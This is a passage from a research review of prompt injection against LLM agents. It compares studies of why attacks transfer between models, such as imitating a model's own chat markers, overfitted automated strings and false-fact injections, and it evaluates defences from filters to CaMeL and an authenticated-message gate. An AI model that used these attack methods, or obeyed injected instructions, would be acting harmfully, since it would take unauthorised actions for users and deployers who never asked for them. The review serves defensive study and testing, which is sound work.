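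Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them varies in quality. An experiment that changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed can show that the factor matters, but a comparison of two commercial models can't, because the models differ in size, training data, input format and safety training.

### Input format

Each developer trains its models on its own markers for who is speaking, so markers that one model was trained on may have little effect on another.

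In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested how much this matters by attacking six open models with the same injected instructions in three versions: plain text, text with the target model's own markers, and text with another model's markers. The table gives average success rates on two benchmarks of simulated agents, calculated here from their results for each pair of models.

| Benchmark | Plain text | Another model's markers | The target's own markers |
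|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 15% | 11% | 46% |
| AgentDojo | 5% | 9% | 32% |

The instructions were the same in every version, so the markers caused the difference. On InjecAgent, injections against GLM-4.5 succeeded 57% of the time with the model's own markers and at most 0.3% of the time with any others or none. A tester who had tried only the other versions would have thought the model almost immune.

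Chang and colleagues also found that attacks transferred better between models with similar formats. They measured similarity by comparing how a model represents the two sets of markers internally. When they attacked Qwen-3 on AgentDojo with five other models' formats, the success rates were 47%, 36%, 27%, 15% and 19%, ordered from the most similar format to the least. The trend was weaker for GPT-oss.

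This part of the evidence is correlational. It covers only five formats, which also differ in other ways, such as how explicitly they separate the speakers. For commercial models with unpublished formats, Chang and colleagues inferred similarity from the success of the attacks, so those results can't also count as evidence that similarity causes success.

A smaller experiment supports the explanation more directly. The researchers replaced characters in each target model's own markers with look-alikes that a person would hardly notice but a model reads as different characters. The success rate fell from 55% to 18% on one model, from 51% to 0.3% on another and from 17% to 1.5% on a third, almost exactly the rates for plain text. The models evidently responded to the particular markers they had learned, not to anything that looked similar.

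This seems to conflict with the finding by Ye and colleagues that role labels hardly affect how a model classifies a passage. They argue that labels and writing style feed the same internal signal, and that style usually has more effect when the two indicate different roles. In four models, text written in a user's style still scored 76% to 88% as user text when it was labelled as a tool's output. Markers might still decide the classification when the style is ambiguous, which would reconcile the two results, but neither study tests this.

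Format can't be the whole explanation, because even without markers, the success rate on InjecAgent ranged from 0% for GLM-4.5 to 50% for Llama-4.

### Text fitted to one model

An automated search adjusts a text according to how a particular model responds to it. The resulting text can exploit quirks that other models don't share, a problem known as overfitting.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) fitted strings to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, some for a single task and others for many tasks at once. They then tried the strings unchanged on seven other models.

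| Target | Success of strings fitted to one task | Success of strings fitted to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |

The difference between the two columns is the best sign of overfitting. Strings fitted to one task did better on the source model, but those fitted to many tasks did better on the larger Qwen models and on Gemini. One would expect this if a very close fit relies on details that don't carry over to other models.

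The fall from 61.3% to 24.7% probably exaggerates the effect, though, because Hofer and colleagues reran only strings that had already worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, the source model. As in the Gray Swan reruns, this selection raises the source model's success rate. The rerun strings came from 20 pairs of user task and attack. Across all 80 pairs in the study, strings fitted to one task succeeded only 23.0% of the time on Qwen3-4B.

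Qwen3-32B may also be harder to attack, whichever string is used. To separate the effect of this resistance from that of the poor fit, the researchers would need to test strings fitted to Qwen3-32B itself. They made a similar comparison for GPT-5, using a different automated method that writes readable text. That method succeeded 4.7% of the time when aimed directly at GPT-5 and 45.2% when aimed at Qwen3-4B, so GPT-5's low score in the table is probably due partly to its own resistance.

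Overfitting is a weaker explanation for attacks that people write in ordinary language. In *LLMail-Inject*, emails written to fool two older models still succeeded 23% of the time against GPT-5.

### Training against familiar attacks

Developers train models to resist known injections, but they don't all use the same examples. A model might therefore resist one style of attack but fail against another that a different developer's model would resist.

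In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in AI systems that review scientific papers. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and hid text in them meant to win a better review. Three models scored each paper three times on the conference's scale from 1 to 10. The researchers developed injections on each model, then tried the most successful injection from each on all three models. The table gives the average scores.

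| Reviewer | No injection | Injection from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Injection from DeepSeek-Chat | Injection from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 10.00 | 8.82 | 9.12 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.84 | 10.00 | 9.78 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.77 | 5.88 | 7.96 |

The injection developed on DeepSeek produced a perfect average score in DeepSeek's own reviews but raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15. Most injections developed on DeepSeek were short, overt commands. Those developed on Gemini were often less blunt, and the best of them raised GPT-5's scores by 1.04. The table includes only one injection from each source, so it is weak evidence about injection styles in general.

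Zhou and colleagues' test with fixed injections gives better evidence. One injection, which contained no overt command, raised scores by 0.82 on GPT-5, 0.92 on DeepSeek and 0.04 on Gemini. Adding an overt command reduced the gain on GPT-5 to 0.20 but increased it to 2.80 on DeepSeek and 1.91 on Gemini.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training taught GPT-5 to recognise overt commands and discount the content that comes with them. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the model's behaviour. Testing it would require comparing the same model with and without that training.

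Ye and colleagues offer indirect support. They had agents summarise a web page containing an injection meant to steal a file. Ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where the rate was 26%. An unfamiliar attack that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded 56% to 70% of the time on every model. A model that reliably kept track of who wrote what should have resisted both, so the researchers conclude that current models resist injections mostly because they have memorised known attacks.

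### Task, prompt and channel

The success rate of injections against the same model can also vary widely with the test setup. In the plain-text tests by Chang and colleagues, injections against Llama-4 succeeded 50.1% of the time on InjecAgent and 1.0% on AgentDojo. For Qwen-3, the rates were 8.5% and 17.5%. Llama-4 was more vulnerable than Qwen-3 on InjecAgent but less vulnerable on AgentDojo, so a claim that an attack works on Llama-4 is incomplete without a description of the setup.

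Some of Llama-4's apparent resistance to injection may come from being poor at tasks in general, as in the tests by Korgul and colleagues. It completed only 22.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks when there was no attack.

Even within a single benchmark, an injection's success also depends on the type of task. Hofer and colleagues found that a plainly worded injection succeeded on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in tasks set in the messaging service Slack, and almost never in tasks involving office files or travel bookings. Their readable attacks on GPT-5 sometimes worked on new combinations of tasks from the areas used to develop the attacks, but never on travel tasks, which they had left out of development. An injection can therefore be overfitted to a type of task as well as to a model.

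The cleanest evidence on how a text's source affects a model comes from an experiment without any attacks. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in a structured data format and to answer in prose. In one condition, they put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. In another, they put both in the user's message. The wording stayed the same, so any difference in the models' responses came from where the instructions were placed.

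Three models followed an instruction more often when it was in the system prompt, by 19 to 45 percentage points. Three others followed it less often there, by 15 to 29 points, and for two the placement made almost no difference. Every model obeyed at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, so the instructions were not too hard to follow.

One of the two indifferent models, Gemma-3-27B, has an input format with no separate place for a system prompt, so software pastes the developer's text into the user's message. This probably explains the result. Format and channel are the same cause in this case.

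The effect of the developer's wording also varied by model. A system prompt that stressed its authority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's. The tests used harmless conflicts between a developer and a user, so the percentages are weak evidence about injections in documents. They still show that a prompt which protects one model may fail to protect its replacement.

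Ye and colleagues found that the later text appeared in the input, the less the model represented it internally as part of the system prompt. Adding the correct labels made no difference. A developer's warning at the end of a long prompt may therefore influence the model less than the same warning at the start.

DeepSeek fits the same pattern, since it responded differently to memory records than to web pages in Wang's tests. "Model-specific" in a report often means specific to one model with one prompt, one task and one channel. If a team changes the prompt, task or channel along with the model, it can't tell which change stopped the injection.

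### Chance

Some differences between models are only differences between runs. Suppose an injection has the same probability p of succeeding on two models, and a tester tries it once on each. The chance that it works on one and fails on the other is

2p(1 − p)

Two models that are equally susceptible to an injection can appear to differ when each is tested only once. If the injection has the same probability p of succeeding on each model, and the trials are independent, the models appear to differ 50% of the time when p = 50% and 18% of the time when p = 10%.

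The 4.7% success rate against GPT-5 is similarly complicated, because the automated attack succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30% of the task pairs. A single attempt would have missed many of these vulnerable pairs. Hofer and colleagues developed a new text for each attempt, so the 30% figure reflects both luck and real differences between the texts.

Chance matters much less when an attack is very reliable. Zhou and colleagues ran one injection on DeepSeek at four temperature settings, which control how random the model's answers are. The average score across 50 papers was between 9.88 and 10.00 at every setting. Repeated runs are most useful for attacks that work only some of the time.

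### Evidence from inside the model

All these explanations concern how models treat text from different sources, so researchers have looked for a distinction between sources in the models' internal activity. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier like the one Ye and colleagues used for role labels. Its score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

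Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether small open models distinguish an instruction from the same words presented as data. They placed the same command in a request to carry it out and in a request to summarise it, with and without quotation marks. Even when the quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer, probes scored 0.924 on a Qwen model and 0.918 on a Llama model. Both models therefore encode the difference between instructions and data internally.

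A probe can read a signal that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the model's activity. In a harmless test where Qwen chose between a weather tool and a calculator, they changed only the part of the signal that separates instructions from data. Edits in the earlier layers never changed Qwen's choice, although the probe could already read the signal there. Edits in later layers changed 82% to 98% of choices. This is causal evidence that the model's decisions are sensitive to the signal, at least in this simple test.

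The results for real attacks were less clear-cut. On one set of simulated Slack tasks, attacks on Qwen succeeded 34.6% of the time, and editing the general instruction-or-data signal made almost no difference. A different edit, derived by comparing successful and failed attacks, lowered the rate to 21.2%. Llama showed the same pattern. The first edit should have helped too if injections worked simply by making the model mistake data for instructions.

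The useful edits were also specific to the channel. One derived from tool outputs lowered the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4% but hardly affected attacks through Slack or the agent's memory. This may partly explain why a model can resist an injection in one channel and obey it in another. Yu and colleagues caution that an edit which changes behaviour does not show how the unedited model reaches its decision.

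Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with Llama-3.1-8B, where the most readable signal was a poor guide to what controlled the model's behaviour. The model nearly always followed the user. A probe could predict which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction based only on the type of conflict, the prompt styles and which instruction was in which channel. One edit raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict, but the edit based on the signal that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%.

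Larger models also contain readable signals. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, to tell whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on unfamiliar attacks and tasks. Two of the models had the signal even before the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, so safety training can't be its only source.

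A model can register an injection and obey it anyway, as in the detection tests by Chen and colleagues. The internal signal that a model has registered an injection also differs between models, and was strongest in the early layers of one Qwen model but about halfway through the layers of GLM-5.2. In some models the signal tracked the idea that an attack was present, and in others it tracked more indirect clues.

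Noticing an injection and being influenced by it may be separate processes. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five internal signals on two open models, with 2,000 attacks on each. Many of the tasks were to summarise a document or extract information from it. The table shows how well two of the signals distinguished attacks from harmless documents.

| Signal | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed |
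|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injection | Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Presence of an injection | Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's task | Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's task | Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The first signal was clearer when the attack failed, perhaps because an obvious injection is easy to notice and reject, while the second was clearer when the attack succeeded. But the successful attacks also differed from the failed ones in wording, length and type, so the comparison shows only a correlation, as Gupta and Tembey acknowledge.

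Chang and colleagues also found that adding a model's own markers raised the injected instruction's share of the attention, relative to the user's instruction, from 47% to 54% in Qwen-3 and from 49% to 68% in GPT-oss. Yet the markers increased the success rate on the same benchmark about twice as much for Qwen-3 as for GPT-oss. The shift in attention may be part of why the markers work, but its size did not predict how much the success rate rose.

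None of these studies takes an injection that one model follows and another does not, and traces where the two models diverge. They show that models contain relevant signals and that some edits change behaviour, but they do not yet explain individual results in a transfer matrix.

### Changing only the summariser

The most useful experiment on a summarising pipeline would change only the model that writes the summary and keep the payloads, prompt, harness and final agent fixed. Two studies from earlier sections come close. Wang gave the same final agent summaries from three models, but with only three runs for each. Fei and colleagues compared three summarisers on the same banking attacks, but all three came from OpenAI.

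A fuller version would use summarisers from several developers and run each payload many times on each. If the researchers developed all the payloads on one summariser, that model would look more vulnerable than the others, for the same reasons that Hofer and colleagues' strings did so well on Qwen3-4B. To avoid this, they could develop an equal number of payloads on each model, or write them all without testing them on any. The results would fill the two matrices described earlier, one for obedience and one for survival.

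A fixed harness is hard to define when comparing models, because each model needs its own input format. The researchers could send every summariser the same typed messages and let its own software add the markers, then repeat the test with the history flattened into plain text. If two models differed only in the flattened version, the way the harness passes on the history would be part of the cause. With open models, they could also edit the internal signals of a summariser that passes the payload on and check whether it then omits the payload.

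## Choosing defences for each stage

Nobody can yet predict reliably which injections a model will resist, so a pipeline's owner has to choose defences by testing them. A defence can act when untrusted text enters the pipeline, when one stage passes its output to the next, or just before an agent acts. Each defence relies on an assumption that an attack may break, and many interfere with legitimate work.

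### Filtering text before a model reads it

A filter inspects incoming text and deletes the suspicious part or rejects the whole document. This relies on injections looking different from ordinary content. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven filters and SecAlign++, a model trained to resist injections, on 13 sets of tasks. The table gives average scores on clean tasks (out of 100) and the percentage of injections that succeeded. The revised injections came from an automated attacker that adjusted its text after each failure.

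| Defence | Method | Clean tasks | Fixed injections, all tasks | Fixed injections, summaries of government reports | Revised injections, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74 | 56 | 85 | 99 |
| PISanitizer | Deletes text | 74 | 11 | 25 | 86 |
| DataFilter | Deletes text | 63 | 37 | 28 | 58 |
| PromptArmor | Deletes text | 74 | 50 | 84 | 92 |
| PIGuard | Rejects documents | 72 | 27 | 80 | 79 |
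| PromptGuard | Rejects documents | 66 | 30 | 85 | 92 |
| DataSentinel | Rejects documents | 55 | 26 | 13 | 45 |
| AttentionTracker | Rejects documents | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SecAlign++ | Trained model | 58 | 4 | 5 | 21 |

PIGuard seems worthwhile on average, since it halves the success of fixed injections and lowers scores on clean tasks by two points, but it barely helped on long government reports. AttentionTracker stopped nearly all injections, but mostly by rejecting documents whether or not they contained injections.

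PromptArmor did better in another evaluation, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), where it lowered the attack success rate from 17.5% to 7.5% while the agent still completed 90% of its tasks. Those percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test cases, so the improvement may be a drop from seven successful attacks to three. A team should therefore test a filter on its own documents before relying on either result.

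Filters do worst when the attacker plants a false fact instead of an instruction. In a question-answering test by Geng and colleagues, false facts produced the attacker's answer 81% of the time without a defence and 67% to 82% of the time with the three filters that delete text. DataSentinel lowered the rate to 44%. AttentionTracker lowered it to 1%, but the system using it scored zero on the clean questions.

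*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in DRIFT, a defence whose filter uses a model to remove instructions that conflict with the user's request. In its 90 test cases, the attacker left the user's task in place and tried to corrupt one decision in it, such as the size of a refund. Attacks that stated a new goal succeeded 15.0% of the time without a defence and 2.4% with the filter. For attacks that sought the same result by misstating the facts, the success rate fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%. The filter still seems worth having, because the agents completed 98% of clean tasks with it.

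Attackers who can keep trying are a bigger problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and beat them all, usually with success rates above 90%. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that testing with fixed attacks overstates protection, even against an attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded. The defences it tested worked best when the user's request was precise, and much less well when the user left details for the agent to find in outside content.

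A filter that passes a fixed test may therefore protect only against people who reuse known injections. Such a filter still has some value, because most of the injections found on the web were copies of a few templates.

### Delimiters and prompt rules

Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text, with an instruction to the model not to follow anything between them. The sandwich defence, a similar method, repeats the user's request after each tool result. Both methods rely on the model to observe the boundary, and they add little overhead. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, repeating the request lowered the average attack success rate from 17.0% to 10.4%, while spotlighting lowered it only to 15.6%. Neither reduced the share of clean tasks completed.

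Markers help only while they surround the text. Fei and colleagues gave an agent with spotlighting the same compaction summaries in two positions. The agent made the attacker's payment in 34 of 64 episodes when the summary was a user message without markers, and in 5 of 64 when it was a tool result inside the markers.

Adding a rule to the summariser's prompt is another simple option. In an October 2026 test, *Compaction Laundering* applied Gemini CLI's rule against injections to a flattened history. Dabirsiaghi also wrote a rule about attribution. The table gives the laundering rates as percentages.

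| Summarising model | No rule | Gemini CLI's rule | Rule about attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 53 | 46 | 42 |
| OpenAI | 83 | 62 | 74 |
| Zhipu | 86 | 60 | 69 |

Gemini CLI's rule reduced laundering by 7, 21 and 26 points on the three models but did not eliminate it on any of them. Each figure comes from 72 runs, so the smallest reduction may be due to chance. The attribution rule did best on Anthropic's model but worse than Gemini CLI's rule on the other two, so a team that changes its summariser should also retest its prompt rules.

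### Defences on the wrong channel

A defence can also fail because the attack arrives through a channel it doesn't inspect. Wang tested a keyword filter on memory writes, a model that checked outgoing tool calls, delimiters around tool results, and all three together. On GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, every attack through tool results or the two-agent relay still succeeded. The delimiters also lowered GPT-4o-mini's success at its real task from 63% to 50%.

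According to Wang, the defences failed because each covered a different channel from the one the attack used. This fits the model that checked outgoing calls, because the injections arrived in incoming text. That model made no difference in the PDF tests either, where attacks still succeeded in 100% of DeepSeek's runs and 33% of GPT-4o-mini's.

The explanation fits the other two defences less well. Wang argues that the memory filter missed records planted before the session began. But in the relay, the first agent wrote the injected text to memory during the session, so the filter should have been able to catch it. In the PDF relay, the same filter stopped all 12 attacks. Wang describes the delimiters as surrounding the tool results that contained the injections, so they may have been in the right place and still failed.

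The samples are also small. Wang reports eight runs per combination. Four defence settings, two models and two kinds of attack would therefore require 128 runs, but Wang counts only 80 attacked text runs with defences, so some combinations must have had fewer runs or been pooled.

Testers can log what each defence receives to check whether the injected text reached a filter. If it didn't, the fix is to move the filter, but moving it won't help if the filter received the text and let it through.

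### Keeping track of who wrote what

Typed messages are the simplest protection at a hand-over, and none of the four harnesses that use them presented the planted approval as genuine. They need little extra computation but depend on the harness assigning roles correctly. A harness that has to flatten the history into plain text can instead escape any text that imitates a speaker label.

*Compaction Laundering* did not test escaping directly. Dabirsiaghi infers the benefit of escaping from runs where the planted text had no label. The table gives laundering rates on flattened histories, averaged over the models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

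| Summarising prompt | Planted text with an imitated label | Planted text without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | 87% | 6% |
| Gemini CLI, no rule | 79% | 28% |
| Gemini CLI, its own rule | 69% | 3% |
| Gemini CLI, attribution rule | 74% | 0% |

Prompt rules did little against imitated labels, but they removed nearly all the laundering that remained when there was no imitated label. A flattening harness should therefore probably use both escaping and a prompt rule, though the combination still needs testing on text that a harness has actually escaped.

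The harness must also label the summary correctly when returning it to the conversation. In October 2026, OpenAI changed Guardian, the part of Codex that reviews actions with side effects, to attribute compaction summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues altered stored summaries to suggest that the user wanted to pay the attacker. The old version approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the new version approved none.

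Even correct labels can't make a document's contents true, and a later stage may still drop them.

### Narrow fields between stages

A stage can't pass on an injected sentence if its output format can't contain one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one agent reads every file, a malicious file can instruct it to email other documents too. In the paper's safer design, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Software collects the matching files, and another model, which never reads the rejected ones, prepares the email.

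A malicious file can still cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but it can't affect the answer for any other file. This protection requires software that rejects any answer except yes or no. It also requires the next model to work only from those answers, because a model that reopens the matching files would read the injection.

Fixed fields lose any information that doesn't fit them. A number, a date or a category from a fixed list leaves little room for an instruction, but a single field for "other comments" lets instructions through again. A summariser that must produce prose can't use this method for its own output, though its owner can restrict what it reads. The fields can also still contain wrong values, as the experiment on scoring CVs showed.

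### Checking what the user really said

After a model writes a summary, software can check the claims that the summary attributes to the user. The harness often still has the user's original messages at that point. *Compaction Laundering* tested a check that compares each such claim with those messages and with the untrusted text. If the claim is more similar to the untrusted text by a set margin, the software marks it as unattributed but leaves it in the summary.

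| Margin | Laundered claims caught | Genuine claims demoted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 6% |
| 0.15 (recommended) | 77% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 56% | 0% |

A simpler version required each claim to match the user's words exactly. It caught nearly everything, but it also demoted at least 72% of genuine claims because good summaries paraphrase.

At the recommended setting, 23% of laundered claims still pass the check. The figures come from attacks that had worked against the summariser but were not adapted to the check, so a determined attacker might do better. A team can use the check alongside escaping, but should not let an agent spend money based on a claim that passed.

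### Limits on what an agent may do

Once injected text reaches the final agent, the remaining defences limit what the agent can do. For example, a sandbox can block network access, and a confirmation prompt can require a person to approve a payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend both as general precautions but warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

An agent's own earlier caution can also help, if compaction preserves it. *Compaction Laundering* describes a live test of Pi in which the agent inspected a web page containing a planted approval and refused to run the command the page recommended. After compaction, it ran the command in 3 of 6 sessions, compared with none of 5 sessions with a clean page. In a later staged test, the conversations contained the agent's written security objections, which the summaries usually kept. The agent ran the command in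 only 1 of 40 attacked runs, even though most summaries with a planted approval still attributed the approval to the user. This suggests instructing the agent to write down its objections and the summariser to keep them, although the study did not test those instructions.

Permission systems such as Progent don't depend on the agent's caution. They assume that the user's request determines which actions are legitimate. That works when an attack needs a tool that the task doesn't require, but many attacks only change a value. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Progent blocked 8 of the 116 harmful calls that two models attempted. For example, the policy allowed a refund because the task required one, and the attacker had changed only the amount.

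### The witnessed-request gate

Progent also depends on identifying which words came from the user, and compaction can obscure this. Changing the summariser's prompt is not enough. When Fei and colleagues prompted the summariser to leave out identifiers, the resulting policies still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking episodes, often because they set no limit on the recipient.

Their alternative, the witnessed-request gate, gives the agent and the permission system different inputs. It works in three steps.

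1. When a user's message arrives, the harness gives it a number and computes a message authentication code. This is a short value that only software with a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the message. The code is the message's witness. Outputs from tools that the deployer trusts can have witnesses too.
2. At compaction, a trusted program copies every witnessed message unchanged and computes another code over the complete list, in order. The agent receives the model's summary as usual.
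3. Before the permission system writes a policy, the gate checks the witnesses, the order and the number of messages. If everything matches, it passes on only those messages. If anything fails, the agent gets an empty policy that allows no tool calls.

In simplified notation, the witness for message i and the code for the list at compaction b are

wᵢ = MAC(K₁; session, i, sender, textᵢ)

σ = MAC(K₂; session, b, m, message₁, …, messageₘ)

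where K₁ and K₂ are secret keys and m is the number of witnessed messages so far. Each check stops a different kind of tampering. A forged message has no valid witness, and a repeated or rearranged one breaks the order. The count catches omissions. If a user orders a payment and later cancels it, a list without the cancellation has one message too few.

Fei and colleagues prove that an accepted list produces the same policy that the user's messages would have produced without compaction. Someone who tampers with the stored messages can therefore block the agent but cannot change its permissions. The proof assumes that the agent cannot access the keys and counters.

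They then reran 40 attacked episodes with different inputs for the permission system and the agent.

| Policy written from | Agent read | Attacks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Messages from the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Messages from the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
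| Messages from the gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

No attack got past the gate when the agent read the summary. But 5 or 6 of the 40 policies would have allowed the attacker's action, because the user's request had not specified the recipient. The absence of successful attacks therefore depends partly on what the agent happened to do. The one attack that succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages had also succeeded without compaction.

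Stronger evidence for the gate comes from sessions in which the user had stated the landlord's account and a notice gave a different one. With the gate's policies in place, the agent tried to pay the false account 34 times, and the system blocked every attempt.

The checks take less than half a millisecond per request. A simpler filter that selects user messages by their labels gave the same results within a single program. The filter failed when the harness read messages back from files the agent could edit, while the gate withstood all eight kinds of tampering tested. If the harness keeps the user's messages where the agent can't write, it doesn't need the authentication codes.

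The gate cannot verify a value that the user leaves to a document. If a user says "pay the account in the landlord's notice", the permission system has the user's exact words but not the true account number. The text-only bound applies here, so the system needs a way to authenticate the notice's source, such as a digital signature. Fei and colleagues tested the gate only on replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a production harness.

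### Separating untrusted text from control

The gate protects the permission check but still lets the agent read whatever the summary contains. A more thorough approach keeps untrusted text away from any model that chooses actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to do this, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

| Design pattern | What it does | What it leaves open or gives up |
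|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A model picks from fixed actions and never reads the results | The agent can't respond to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | A model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | An injection can change the contents of a call, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | Separate models read each document and return restricted answers | An injection can change the answer for its own document |
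| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | An injection can change the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | A model writes a program that runs the tools and passes data between them | An injection can change the data in the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before later steps | It does not cover injections in documents |

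CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL's planning model reads only the user's request and writes a restricted Python program for the task. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A second model, which cannot use tools, extracts or summarises untrusted text.

The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks those tags and allows or denies the call. Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's meetings to be emailed to a colleague. An injection in a calendar entry might corrupt the summary, but it can't add a second email to the program, because the planning model never reads the calendar.

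In a summarising pipeline, this means an agent can forward a summary without reading it. But it can't freely decide what to do based on what the summary says, which is often the reason for having an agent.

Zhang and colleagues compared CaMeL with six other defences on five models. The table gives average percentages.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
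|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 95.3 | 83.7 |
| Spotlighting | 15.6 | 98.7 | 85.8 |
| Repeating the request | 10.4 | 98.5 | 89.4 |
| DRIFT's filter | 6.6 | 98.0 | 93.3 |
| DRIFT's filter and plan checks | 7.0 | 88.9 | 83.4 |
| Progent | 15.4 | 74.9 | 65.0 |
| ARGUS, which looks for evidence supporting each action | 9.8 | 78.9 | 69.8 |
| CaMeL | 1.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 |

CaMeL has the lowest attack success rate, at 1.3%, but an agent that seldom finishes a task also has few chances to do harm. Dividing successful attacks by tasks completed under attack adjusts for this, though only roughly, since an attack can succeed in a run where the task fails. The result is about 9 successful attacks per 100 completed tasks for CaMeL, 7 for DRIFT's filter and 20 with no defence. *The Devil is in the Context* reports a similar trade-off, with CaMeL lowering attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completing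 27.5% of tasks.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller drop in task success. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop may be smaller partly because they used CaMeL without policies on the values in tool calls. Zhang and colleagues required values such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields, a rule that is hard to satisfy when the task is to read those values from a document. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes its program before any tool has run.

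Their main finding is that protecting each agent separately did not protect the systems they built, in which one CaMeL agent delegates work to others. The first agent never exposed its planning model to untrusted text, but it could paste that text into its message to the next agent. The next agent treated the whole message as its user's request, much as Progent did with a compaction summary.

The repair uses two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with the two channels. The repair lowered the agents' success on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.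 The repair's design is a better reason to trust it than these attack results, because the attacks were fixed and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without a defence. The two channels stop untrusted data from becoming an instruction, however persuasive the text is, but the data can still influence which branch of an existing program runs.

Systems that borrow only part of CaMeL may not get its protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL that checks an agent's shell commands against a policy derived from the user's request. This version hardly changed the attack success rate. Progent, also adapted to shell commands, lowered task success by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the study measured it. These conclusions apply only to the study's own adaptations of the two defences.

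The extra planning also costs money. In a test of 17 computer tasks with up to five attempts each, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports model fees of $5.40 for CaMeL, rising to $11.57 or $18.37 with additional checks on what the screen displayed. CaMeL produced about 35 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a housing association receives letters and invoices from contractors. An extractor records the contractor, amount, account number and any request. A summariser writes a daily digest, and an agent reads it, answers letters and prepares payments when staff ask it to. (The association and all its numbers are invented.)

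The tester collects 100 real documents and makes three altered copies of each. One contains an explicit command, one a false approval and one a false account number in otherwise ordinary text. The tester uses the unaltered documents for the clean runs. Before starting, the tester decides what to record and what counts as a failure.

| Stage | Record | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The text before and after filtering | The filter removes genuine content |
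| Extractor | Each value beside the correct one | A wrong amount or account, or an instruction in a field |
| Summariser | The exact input with its roles, and whether planted text survived as an instruction, a fact or a warning | A contractor's claim attributed to staff, or a missing invoice |
| Agent | The policy, the messages behind it, and every call it attempted | Any payment or email that staff did not authorise |

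If a conversion error kept the injected text from reaching the extractor, the run is invalid and the tester repeats it. If a filter removed the text, the run counts as a success for the filter, but the tester still needs runs with the filter off to test the later stages.

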